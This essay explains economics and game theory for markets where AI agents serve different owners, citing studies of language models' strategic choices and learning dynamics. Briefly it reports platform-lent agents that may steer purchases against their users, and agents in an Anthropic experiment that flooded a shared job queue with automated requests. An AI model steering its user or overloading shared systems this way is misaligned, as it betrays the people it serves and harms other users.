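# Markets of AI agents with different owners: what changes when many learning agents with conflicting goals interact

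## What changes when every AI agent in a market has a different owner?

In economics, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else, as an estate agent acts for the seller of a house. An AI agent is software that does this. Companies already offer AI agents that shop, search for products and negotiate, with mixed results. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to be adopted first where people already pay human intermediaries, as they do in housing, job search and some kinds of investment. Much research on groups of AI agents is about teams that one developer builds for one purpose, but the agents in a market serve many people and firms who want different things, and nobody designs all of them.

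Suppose a traveller's software books a room from the software that sets a hotel's prices. Each program is an agent, meaning that it chooses actions in a market on someone's behalf. The traveller and the hotel are the owners, the people or firms whose gains and losses determine how well their agents have done. Economists call them "principals". The provider is the company that built the model or algorithm an agent runs on, and both owners may well use the same provider. The booking site is the market designer because it decides what agents may see and offer. In other markets, an exchange or a regulator does this. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much a party wants them. If the traveller prefers a quiet room at $120 to a noisy one at $90, the quiet room has the higher utility for the traveller.

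In a market of AI agents, utilities can be misaligned between owners or between an agent and its own owner. A traveller wants a low room price and the hotel wants a high one, so their interests conflict even if both agents serve their owners perfectly. An agent can also work against its owner. *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a tool that saves its user hours and finds a price the user likes, but the user cannot tell whether the tool has an incentive to promote sponsored products. According to Shahidi and colleagues, this risk depends on who supplies the agent. A "bring-your-own" agent carries its user's instructions from site to site. A "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes, gets better data but may steer purchases toward whatever suits the platform. Making agents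 more faithful to their users would stop the steering but would not resolve the conflict over price between the traveller and the hotel.

The two kinds of software that matter most are learning algorithms that set prices and language models. A pricing algorithm of this kind keeps an estimate of what each available action earns. It tries an action, observes the profit, updates the estimate, and comes to favour the actions with high estimates, so it learns a pricing rule that nobody wrote. A language model's provider trains it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, then adjusts it further, for example by rewarding the outputs the provider wants. The model writes by repeatedly giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and drawing one. It becomes an agent when someone gives it instructions and tools, such as a web browser or a payment account.

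### How much power does the designer have?

In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman argued for using economics to study how AI agents with different owners interact. They expected many parties to own and run AI systems, with goals that might not align. Researchers had tended to classify multi-agent systems by whether their agents were "cooperative" or "self-interested." Parkes and Wellman attributed the distinction to how much control the designer is assumed to have. A designer who programs every agent can make them cooperate by giving them all the same goal. In their view, agents are called "self-interested" when the designer programs only one of them and cannot set the goals of the rest.

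The designer of a single agent takes the world as given, including the other agents, and looks for the best behaviour within it. A market designer can change the rules but cannot program the participants, so they look for rules that lead to a decent result even with agents that other people built for their own purposes. The auctions that sell advertising space beside search results are a familiar example.

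Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, make nearly the same distinction using current examples. A coding system may contain a planner, an executor and a reviewer, but they all work to produce one piece of code, and the system as a whole is the agent. Traders in a financial market may all have the same goal of maximising their own profit, but they count as separate agents because each can pursue that goal at the others' expense. The distinction depends on whether the goals can conflict, as identical goals often do.

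If the buyer's agent and the seller's agent in the hotel market use the same language model, the model provider's training choices may shape both, even though the provider owns none of the agents and writes none of the market's rules.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game for illustrating conflict between owners. Two agents, A and B, simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

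| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1, though each would get 4 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing only its own choice. A party that switched to cooperating while the other defected would get 0 instead of 1.

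A single designer of both agents would program them to cooperate and collect 8 in total. Someone who designs only agent A can do no better than to make it defect. A market designer can make cooperation dominant by fining defectors. With a fine of 3, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 instead of 6, and defecting against a defector yields −2 instead of 1. Any fine above 2 has the same effect. Another remedy is a trusted mediator that acts for both agents. But "cooperation" means only that the two players do well. If they are rival shops that cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more.

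Language models don't play the game as theory prescribes, and they differ from one another. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 standard games. In prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-shot experiments. Some of the games lasted ten rounds, which the players knew in advance. Theory predicts that both players will defect in every round of such a game. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both defect then. Cooperating in round nine therefore can't win cooperation in round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54% through round nine, then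 fell to zero in round ten.

Newer models have since replaced these, and Affonso's results give a good reason not to extrapolate to them. Cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A model's provider predicted cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. An owner who upgrades an agent's model may therefore change how the agent treats others without intending to.

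### Why economists cannot just relabel people as agents

Ordinary economic analysis assumes that people in a market have stable preferences, choose rationally (in the thin sense that some utility function fits their choices), and decide independently of one another. It also assumes that the market has already reached equilibrium when economists describe it. People violate all of these assumptions to some degree, but the analysis often still holds because the violations are small or cancel out across many people. AI agents may violate the assumptions more, less, or in different ways.

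Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue against simply applying economic theory about people to AI agents, though they see why the idea appeals. Engineers build AI systems to optimise, which is what economic theory assumes people do, and some experiments find that language models, whose training data included economics textbooks, behave like the maximisers those textbooks describe. But the evidence is thin and quickly goes out of date. An earlier draft by Hadfield and Koh cited a test of strategic economic reasoning on which the best model of 2024 did only 33% better than guessing, and we can infer little from that result about the models of late 2026. They also point out that a slight difference between human and AI behaviour can grow in equilibrium, since every agent responds to every other. Their most fundamental objection is that an agent may be an excellent optimiser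 while its builders remain unsure what it optimises, because the rewards they write, like contracts, never cover every case.

AI agents differ from people in some ways that are unrelated to how well they reason. Agents might read one another's source code, which changes even a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each owner submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each owner gets 4. If one owner submits a different program, the other program defects and that owner gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Moshe Tennenholtz described this in 2004 and called it "program equilibrium". People cannot inspect each other's intentions in this way. Hadfield and Koh add that agents might choose what to remember, and that their preferences might change mid-game, perhaps because the owner rewrites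 them.

### The case that AI agents fit the theory better

Parkes and Wellman, by contrast, suggested that AI agents might fit the idealised assumptions of economics better than people do, and named such agents *machina economicus*. Shahidi and colleagues describe how buyers could benefit. Many people choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and the phone companies profit. An agent that calculated the costs would prevent this, and would probably ignore nudges and exaggerated sales claims too. Market rules that are too demanding for people, such as those that require ranking thousands of options, would become practical.

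Early evidence suggested that a language model's choices could be highly consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. They scored its choices on an index that reaches 1 when some utility function fits them perfectly. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, higher than human subjects. But the tasks offered only two goods and relatively few budgets, so the model had few chances to be inconsistent. The review also cites later work in which assigning the model a role such as "economist", as owners often do, made its choices noticeably less consistent.

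In a more thorough test, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. When one portfolio had both a higher expected return and lower risk, every model preferred it. The models' preferences were almost never circular. This matters in a market because a buyer who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but less money. All twelve models were risk averse, though the degree varied nearly fourfold.

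The failures were in the strength of the models' preferences. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two over the other. When given two identical portfolios, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Buchanan and Foster note that this affects choices only when a model is nearly indifferent between the options, and that a bias between identical options costs the owner nothing. That is true, but shops sell many nearly identical products, so whoever orders the list could decide which one an agent buys.

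Models are less consistent when their judgments are money amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user and asked two kinds of questions. One asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. The other asked how much the price of one of two offers would have to change for the user to find them equally attractive. The difference between two answers of the first kind should match the answer to the second. For example, if two rooms have the same price and the user would pay at most $200 for one and $170 for the other, the second room should need a $30 discount. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, and they favored different items in 2.1% to 12.5%. Even the best-fitting utility function had errors of 1.6% to 6.1% of the price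 for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels, though the hotel questions were structured differently, which may partly explain the gap. People are also inconsistent about money, and the study had no human comparison group.

The task an agent is doing also affects how it makes trade-offs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same either-or questions, first on their own and then as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across more than 1.2 million choices, the models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. The questions were about countries and human lives, so the results may not apply to buying and selling.

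*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) reports more reassuring results. In tests on air travel, restaurants and consumer products, each of nine models was self-consistent, and the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. The two results are compatible, since rewording a request is a much smaller change than giving the model a different job. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such tests as sensitive to prompt, model, version and domain, which seems about right. On present evidence, language models are fairly reliable at judging which of two things is better but unreliable at judging how much better, which is what prices depend on.

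*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reports that language models were more susceptible to nudges than people were, which counts against the idea that agents will shrug them off. Later models may improve, but sellers will also learn what sways an agent. Shahidi and colleagues themselves observe that firms have begun writing web content for language models to read.

### Predictable agents, and copies of them

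A buyer with odd tastes harms mainly itself. In a contest, an odd habit is something for an opponent to exploit. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models on a version of matching pennies, a game in which the row player wants to match and the column player wants to mismatch. In one version the prizes were these, with Row's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
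| **Bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

No fixed choice is safe, so in equilibrium both players randomise. Suppose Row plays Top with probability *p*. Column then expects 10*p* + 20(1 − *p*) from Left and 20*p* + 10(1 − *p*) from Right. Column will randomise only if these are equal, which requires *p* to be one half. Row's $80 payoff doesn't enter this calculation, but it does affect how Column plays. Column must play Left just one time in eight to keep Row from always playing Top. Row then earns $18.75 on average.

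With step-by-step reasoning, the models chose Top, the option with the big prize, in 95% to 99.7% of replies in games with this ratio of prizes. In a 2001 experiment, 96% of human subjects did the same. A column player who knows this plays Right every time and holds Row to little more than $10. Foster also told the models what probabilities to use, but none could follow them reliably without a random-number tool. The tool largely fixed that problem, but most models remained exploitable in the game itself.

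When the big prize was only $20, so that every match paid Row the same, the models seemed to play better than they did. Gemma 4 picked whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, and the other five models did almost the same. Because Foster had shuffled the order, their choices split nearly evenly between the two actions. This casts some doubt on Affonso's claim that models come close to equilibrium in matching pennies, because Affonso also randomised the option labels.

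Habits like these undermine the assumption of independent decision-makers. Foster warns that owners who delegate to the same model may inherit the same bias, so an opponent who has learned to beat one agent has a head start against the others. Shared biases also distort prices. Hadfield and Koh explain that in a large market, agents' errors leave prices roughly right as long as the errors are independent and average zero. But if a thousand shoppers use copies of one agent that favors a particular marketplace, their errors push prices the same way instead of mostly cancelling out, and adding more copies doesn't help.

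*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) offers some support for the remaining assumption, that play is already in equilibrium. Agents that learn from past rounds to predict their opponents' actions, and respond reasonably well to those predictions, should eventually come close to Nash equilibrium play. The proof applies to interactions that repeat forever, but owners replace their models every few months. It also doesn't establish which equilibrium the agents will approach. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant defection is one equilibrium. If the players are patient, another is for each to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever, because a defector gains 2 once and then loses 3 in every later round.

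## Where do agents end up when each is learning from the others?

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle and each lets a learning algorithm set the price. While shop B charges $40, shop A's algorithm learns that $39 earns the most. B's algorithm then records weaker sales at $40 and drops its price to $36. What A's algorithm learned about $39 is now out of date, and the same will happen to whatever it learns next once B's algorithm responds. When several agents learn at once, each agent's best action changes as the others adapt, partly in response to what that agent did.

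Many pricing studies use an algorithm called Q-learning, including some in which the agents learned to keep prices high. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimates, one for each action *a* in each situation *s*. The estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), is the total profit the agent expects from taking that action and then acting well afterwards. After each action, the agent makes this update:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

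Here *r* is the profit the agent has just earned, *s′* is the situation it now faces, and max Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest estimate among the actions *a′* available in *s′*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later profit count for less. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose the estimate for charging $39 is 100. The agent charges $39, earns 12, and reaches a situation whose highest estimate is 104. With γ = 0.95, the new evidence is 12 + 0.95 × 104 = 110.8. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, to 101.08. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random.

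For a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, Q-learning is proven to find the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and lowers α at a suitable pace. The proof depends on each action in a given situation always having the same chances of each result. That condition fails when a rival is also learning, because A's profit at $39 depends on B's pricing rule, which keeps changing.

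The computer scientist Yoav Shoham (2008) pointed out that when several agents learn at once, nobody can separate learning from teaching. If shop B matches every price cut within the hour, it teaches shop A's algorithm that price cuts don't raise profits. The question of how best to learn is then no longer well defined, because the answer depends on who else is learning and how.

### What low regret guarantees

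Regret is a more modest standard. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single fixed action throughout. After *T* rounds it is

R(*T*) = max over *a* of Σ *u*(*a*, *b*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is the agent's action in round *t*, *b*ₜ is what everyone else did in that round, *u* is the agent's payoff, and both sums run over all *T* rounds. In the simplest version of matching pennies, Row earns 1 whenever the coins match and loses 1 whenever they don't. Over ten rounds, Column shows heads seven times and Row matches five times, so Row ends with 0. Showing heads every time would have earned 7 − 3 = 4. Row's regret is 4, or 0.4 per round.

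An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other players do. In multiplicative weights, a standard example, the agent gives each action a weight and plays it with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, the agent multiplies each action's weight by a factor that is larger the better that action did or would have done. The algorithm is no-regret if the agent makes these adjustments smaller over time at the right rate.

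If every agent's average regret goes to zero, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no agent could gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carried on as before. The result holds because an agent's average regret is what it would have gained, on average over the record of play, from the best such commitment. However, the record need not settle on any single equilibrium in the set, and play can keep shifting forever.

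Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but some coarse correlated equilibria are very different from any Nash equilibrium. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example based on rock-paper-scissors. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a tie scores −6 for both players. It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to choose each move a third of the time, and each then averages −2 per round. If a coin flip instead decides which player shows scissors and which shows paper, they never tie, and each averages 0. A player who committed to rock before the flip would also average 0, while paper would average −3.5 and scissors −2.5. Neither player gains by committing, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who knew the flip had assigned them paper would switch to rock and beat the other's scissors.

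In that game, learners can do better than the Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, low regret hurts both players. Defecting always earns more, so an agent that keeps cooperating accumulates regret. If both agents use no-regret algorithms, they eventually stop cooperating, and each earns 1 per round instead of 4. The regret calculation assumes that B would have charged the same prices whatever A did. Two patient agents that cooperate under threat of retaliation therefore each have a regret of 6 − 4 = 2 per round, although neither would gain by defecting. Low regret is a sensible aim for one small trader among thousands, whose moves nobody responds to, but much less so for one of two rival shops.

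It is hard to design agents that learn to play Nash equilibria in general. *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025) cites proofs that no simple "uncoupled" learning rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each agent adjusts without knowing the other players' payoffs, which is normal when agents have rival owners. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) also notes that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, which means researchers believe there is no fast general way to do it. The more encouraging proof described earlier assumes that agents predict their opponents well.

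### Average play can settle while actual play does not

Two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, are the easiest case. If both players' average regret vanishes, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Researchers often describe this as "converging to equilibrium", which is misleading because the strategies the players use from round to round may not converge.

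Now both players in matching pennies use multiplicative weights. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both show heads half the time. After every round, both players multiply each action's weight by 2^*u*, where *u* is that action's average payoff against the opponent's current probabilities. Row starts at 60% heads and Column at 50%.

In round one, Row would average zero with either action, so its probabilities don't change. Column, who wants a mismatch, averages −0.2 with heads and 0.2 with tails. The update multiplies Column's weight on heads by 0.871 and its weight on tails by 1.149, so its chance of heads falls to 0.871 / (0.871 + 1.149), or 43%. Row now does better by playing tails more often, and its chance of heads drops to 55% in round three and 46% in round four. Once Row's chance of heads falls below one half, Column starts moving back towards heads. The players keep circling the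 equilibrium, getting further from it each time. The table shows the starting position and then the rounds in which Row reached a turning point.

| Round | Row's chance of heads | Column's chance of heads | Row's average so far | Column's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 13 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 21 | 0.005 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
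| 32 | 0.9997 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 48 | 0.00002 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 67 | 0.999999 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 91 | 0.0000001 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

The averages wobble around one half, and their largest errors shrink from about 10 percentage points around round 20 to about 7 around round 90. Actual play moves further from one half, and by round 91 Row's chance of showing heads is roughly one in ten million.

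Both can happen because Row's odds keep a running tally of how far Column has strayed from one half. When Column shows heads with probability *y*, Row multiplies its odds of heads by 4^(2*y* − 1). If the odds have changed by a factor of 2^*k* after *T* rounds, Column's average is exactly *k*/(4*T*) away from one half. The peaks of *k* grow by about 4 with every half lap, but the laps also get longer, so *k* grows more slowly than *T* and Column's average approaches one half.

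Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that this outward drift occurs whenever a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, even if the players adjust at different speeds or adjust less and less over time. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) traced the path of gradient descent, a related learning rule, in games with two actions per player. Each lap adds a constant distance and takes time proportional to the distance already reached. Total regret therefore grows only with the square root of *T*, and average play converges exactly to equilibrium.

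In the worked example, the players respond to each other's probabilities, but real agents usually see only each other's moves. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that when players respond to randomly drawn moves, their behaviour still concentrates on near-certain choices, the opposite of what equilibrium play in the coin game requires.

A small change to the algorithm helps. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) studied an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights, which gives extra weight to the most recent payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. In zero-sum games, both its actual play and its average play converge. But someone would have to get both owners to use it, and most markets aren't zero-sum, since a buyer and a seller who agree on a price usually both gain.

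### When learning turns chaotic

Play can also become chaotic, meaning that it never settles into a repeating pattern and tiny differences at the start can grow until play can't be predicted far ahead. In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer found chaos even when two players were learning a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors.

Chaos of that kind may not leave the players worse off. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) notes that in the zero-sum version of this game, the players still earn their equilibrium payoffs on average. The paper also describes a case where chaos does leave people worse off. A large population repeatedly chooses between two resources, such as two roads, and each becomes slower in proportion to the number of people using it. Everyone learns by multiplicative weights. Traffic settles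 at an equilibrium if they all learn slowly, but becomes chaotic if they all learn fast enough and the roads differ in how quickly they clog. The average number of users on each road still converges to the equilibrium number, but the average travel time is higher than at equilibrium.

A simpler example with two identical roads shows where the extra delay comes from. Suppose there are 100 drivers, and each one's delay in minutes equals the number of cars on the chosen road. With 50 on each, total delay is 50 × 50 + 50 × 50 = 5,000 minutes. If traffic instead alternates between 80–20 and 20–80, each road still averages 50 cars, but total delay rises to 6,400 + 400 = 6,800 minutes because 80 of the 100 drivers are on the crowded road each day. An economist who looked only at average traffic would find what the theory predicts and miss the extra 1,800 minutes.

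To examine how often play settles, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, randomly generated two-player games with 50 possible moves for each player. Both players learned by a rule like multiplicative weights, except that old payoffs could fade from memory. Play tended to settle when memories were short and one player's gains were close to the other's losses. It tended to cycle or become chaotic when memories were long and the two players' payoffs were unrelated. In the most extreme runs, a move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² and later become highly likely.

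Forgetting also makes the coin game more stable. If both players discard more than about 28% of their accumulated scores every round, play that starts near one half returns there instead of spiralling away. Agents with more data therefore won't necessarily make a market more stable.

Galla and Farmer also conjecture that no algorithm can learn some games. An observant opponent can predict and exploit play that follows a simple cycle, but no realistic amount of data would reveal a pattern in chaos with enough dimensions. The conjecture rests on one family of learning rules and on random payoffs, whereas real markets have more structure (for example, cutting a price usually increases sales). But adding players seems to make the problem worse. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that the range of settings in which learning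 converges shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows.

### Is equilibrium still a useful guide?

Shoham doubted it for practical reasons. In the trading agent competition, a contest between programs written by different teams, Nash equilibrium played a role in almost none of the entries. The same was true of chess and checkers programs, whose builders spent most of their effort on search, planning and evaluating positions, and comparatively little on reasoning about the opponent. Shoham suggested that game theorists start with agents that reason very little about one another and add sophistication where needed, instead of starting with perfect reasoners and trying to make them less perfect.

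Shoham also cautioned that it was premature to write off Nash equilibrium as irrelevant. Two programs in the trading competition used an approximate form of it, and a leading poker program computed equilibria of a simplified version of the game. Poker has since become the best example of the idea's usefulness, since the programs that beat top professionals at two-player poker used regret-minimising algorithms to approximate equilibrium. But two-player poker is zero-sum, and the programs could practise against themselves for as long as their builders liked. Neither condition holds for a shop's pricing agent. Equilibrium seems to be a decent guide to long-run averages in some kinds of game, but a poor guide to the price a customer will see on a particular day.

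### The $23.7 million book

Agents can produce a runaway result without learning. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (April 2011), the biologist Michael Eisen described the pricing of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than a million dollars each, and their prices were rising. Eisen checked the page repeatedly and worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

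Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to win an order, which it would fill by buying the book elsewhere. It would therefore have needed to charge more than the other seller.

Together, the rules multiply both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684 in each daily round, a rise of 26.8%, so prices double about every three days. Starting from $134.97, bordeebook's price would take about 51 days to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93. Both rules are satisfied only when both prices are zero, and any positive price moves away from zero. If the product of the multipliers had been below 1, both prices would have fallen towards zero.

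The price peaked on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. A cap on either seller's price would have stopped the climb. An algorithm that learned from profits might also have stopped it, because it would have made no sales at $2 million. The episode did no real harm, because customers could see that the price was absurd and buy a used copy, but a loop that raised prices by 1% a month would be harder to spot.

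### When the agents are near-copies

The two booksellers followed different rules, but agents that share a model and have similar instructions and tools tend to make the same choices at the same time.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several experiments with groups of the company's Claude models. In one, agents had to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

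Part of this is ordinary congestion. Asking more often helps each agent whatever the others do, so a varied group of agents might eventually have flooded the queue too. We can't tell from the result how much of the damage came from that incentive and how much from the agents' similarity. Similarity does make the flood more sudden, because when one agent thinks of asking more often, nearly all of them do. In a varied group, some agents would be slow to think of it or reluctant to do it.

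Other results in the study show that such agents can make very similar choices even when nothing pushes them to. Thirty agents built on one model started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

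In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which severely reduced their earnings. Anthropic gives no figures for this game, so it is hard to say how robust the result is. It is still discouraging, because near-copies should find it easier to cooperate than strangers do. If two agents are bound to make the same choice, they can only both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer cooperation.

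Correlated choices matter to markets because much of commerce depends on people not all doing the same thing at once. A shop stocks enough for a typical day, a bank holds enough cash for typical withdrawals, and a trader who wants to sell needs someone else to want to buy.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 50% chance of ordering a product today. If they decide independently, the number of orders has a standard deviation of about 16, so a shop with 550 units will almost never run out. If they are exact copies in identical circumstances, the shop gets either 1,000 orders or none. For cases in between, let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' choices. The variance of the average choice is then

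σ² [ (1 − ρ)/*N* + ρ ]

where σ² is the variance of one agent's choice and *N* is the number of agents. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, which is the averaging that markets rely on. The second term doesn't shrink at all. With a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation in the example rises from 16 orders to 52, and the 1,000 agents are about as steady as 91 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are about as steady as two.

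Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. That should lower the correlation, although from the arithmetic it seems the correlation has to be very low before averaging works well again. Variety also doesn't always prevent chaos. When Bielawski and colleagues simulated 999 types of agent choosing between roads, each type with its own combination of learning speed and starting belief, traffic was still chaotic.

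Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on protocols, which would depend on their willingness to cooperate. Computer networks have long handled a similar problem by having each machine wait a random time before it tries again, so that identical machines don't keep sending at the same moment. Language models may need a random-number tool to do this, because they randomised poorly in Foster's experiments.

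## Why would an owner give an agent goals other than the owner's own?

Before an agent acts in a market, its owner chooses a model, adds tools and gives the agent a goal. How well those choices work depends on what rival owners have chosen, so the owners are also playing a game, one level above their agents' game. An owner can sometimes earn more by giving its agent a goal that differs from the owner's.

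### The agent design game

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, call this contest the agent design game. Each owner *i* picks one agent *a*ᵢ from those available to it. These agents can differ in model, prompt, tools and so on. The chosen agents then interact, and owner *i* gets *u*ᵢ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), its expected gain from the interaction minus the cost of its agent. In a Nash equilibrium, no owner would gain by replacing only its own agent.

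In their example, two agents bargain over a contract. Each owner chooses an expensive model or a cheap one, and Owner 2 also decides whether to add a tool that looks up market prices. Expensive models make the contract worth more in total. The tool also adds a little value, but it mainly increases Owner 2's share. Each cell gives Owner 1's payoff, then Owner 2's.

| | Owner 1: expensive | Owner 1: cheap |
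|---|---|---|
| **Owner 2: expensive** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Owner 2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Owner 2: expensive + tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Owner 2: cheap + tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Whatever the other owner chooses, Owner 1 does better with the cheap model, and Owner 2 does best with the cheap model and the tool. In the only equilibrium, therefore, each earns 3.90. If both bought the expensive model and Owner 2 did without the tool, Owner 1 would earn 3.91 and Owner 2 would earn 4.23. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, although Owner 1 would gain only 0.01.

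The tool causes most of the loss. When both models are cheap, it costs 0.91 and adds only 0.24 to the value of the contract. Owner 2 still buys it because it raises Owner 2's share from 45% to 53%. The purchase increases Owner 2's earnings by 0.05 and reduces Owner 1's by 0.72. With cheap models and no tool, the two owners would earn 8.47 together, the highest total in the table. But Owner 2 would get 3.85, slightly less than at equilibrium, so it would want compensation for giving up the tool.

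Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the numbers to produce a bad equilibrium, so their example shows that such equilibria are possible but not how common they are. They use it to argue for mediators that would steer owners towards better designs.

### Lying to an agent about costs

Owners can also choose what their agents try to maximise. Economists studied this choice in the 1980s, with human managers instead of software. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) showed that when a few firms compete, owners who care only about profit will almost never tell their managers to maximise profit.

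Suppose two firms sell the same product and each firm's agent decides how much to sell. Price minus cost is 30 minus total output. If the rival sells *q*₂, an agent that pursues true profit maximises *q*₁(30 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), so it sells *q*₁ = (30 − *q*₂)/2. When both agents do this, each sells 10. The price is then 10 above cost, and each owner earns 100.

Now Owner 1 tells its agent to treat cost as 6 lower than it is. The agent maximises *q*₁(36 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), so it sells (36 − *q*₂)/2, while the rival's agent still sells (30 − *q*₁)/2. Both conditions hold when Owner 1's agent sells 14 and the rival's sells 8. The price is 8 above the true cost, so Owner 1 earns 14 × 8 = 112 and the rival earns 64.

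Owner 1's agent sells 14, but against a rival selling 8, Owner 1's true profit would be highest at 11. If the agent pursued true profit, though, it would cut its output towards 11, the rival's agent would respond by selling more, and both would end up back at 10. The false cost keeps the agent at 14, so the rival's agent does best by selling only 8.

The rival's owner can use the same trick.

| | Rival tells the truth | Rival understates cost by 6 |
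|---|---|---|
| **Owner tells the truth** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| **Owner understates cost by 6** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |
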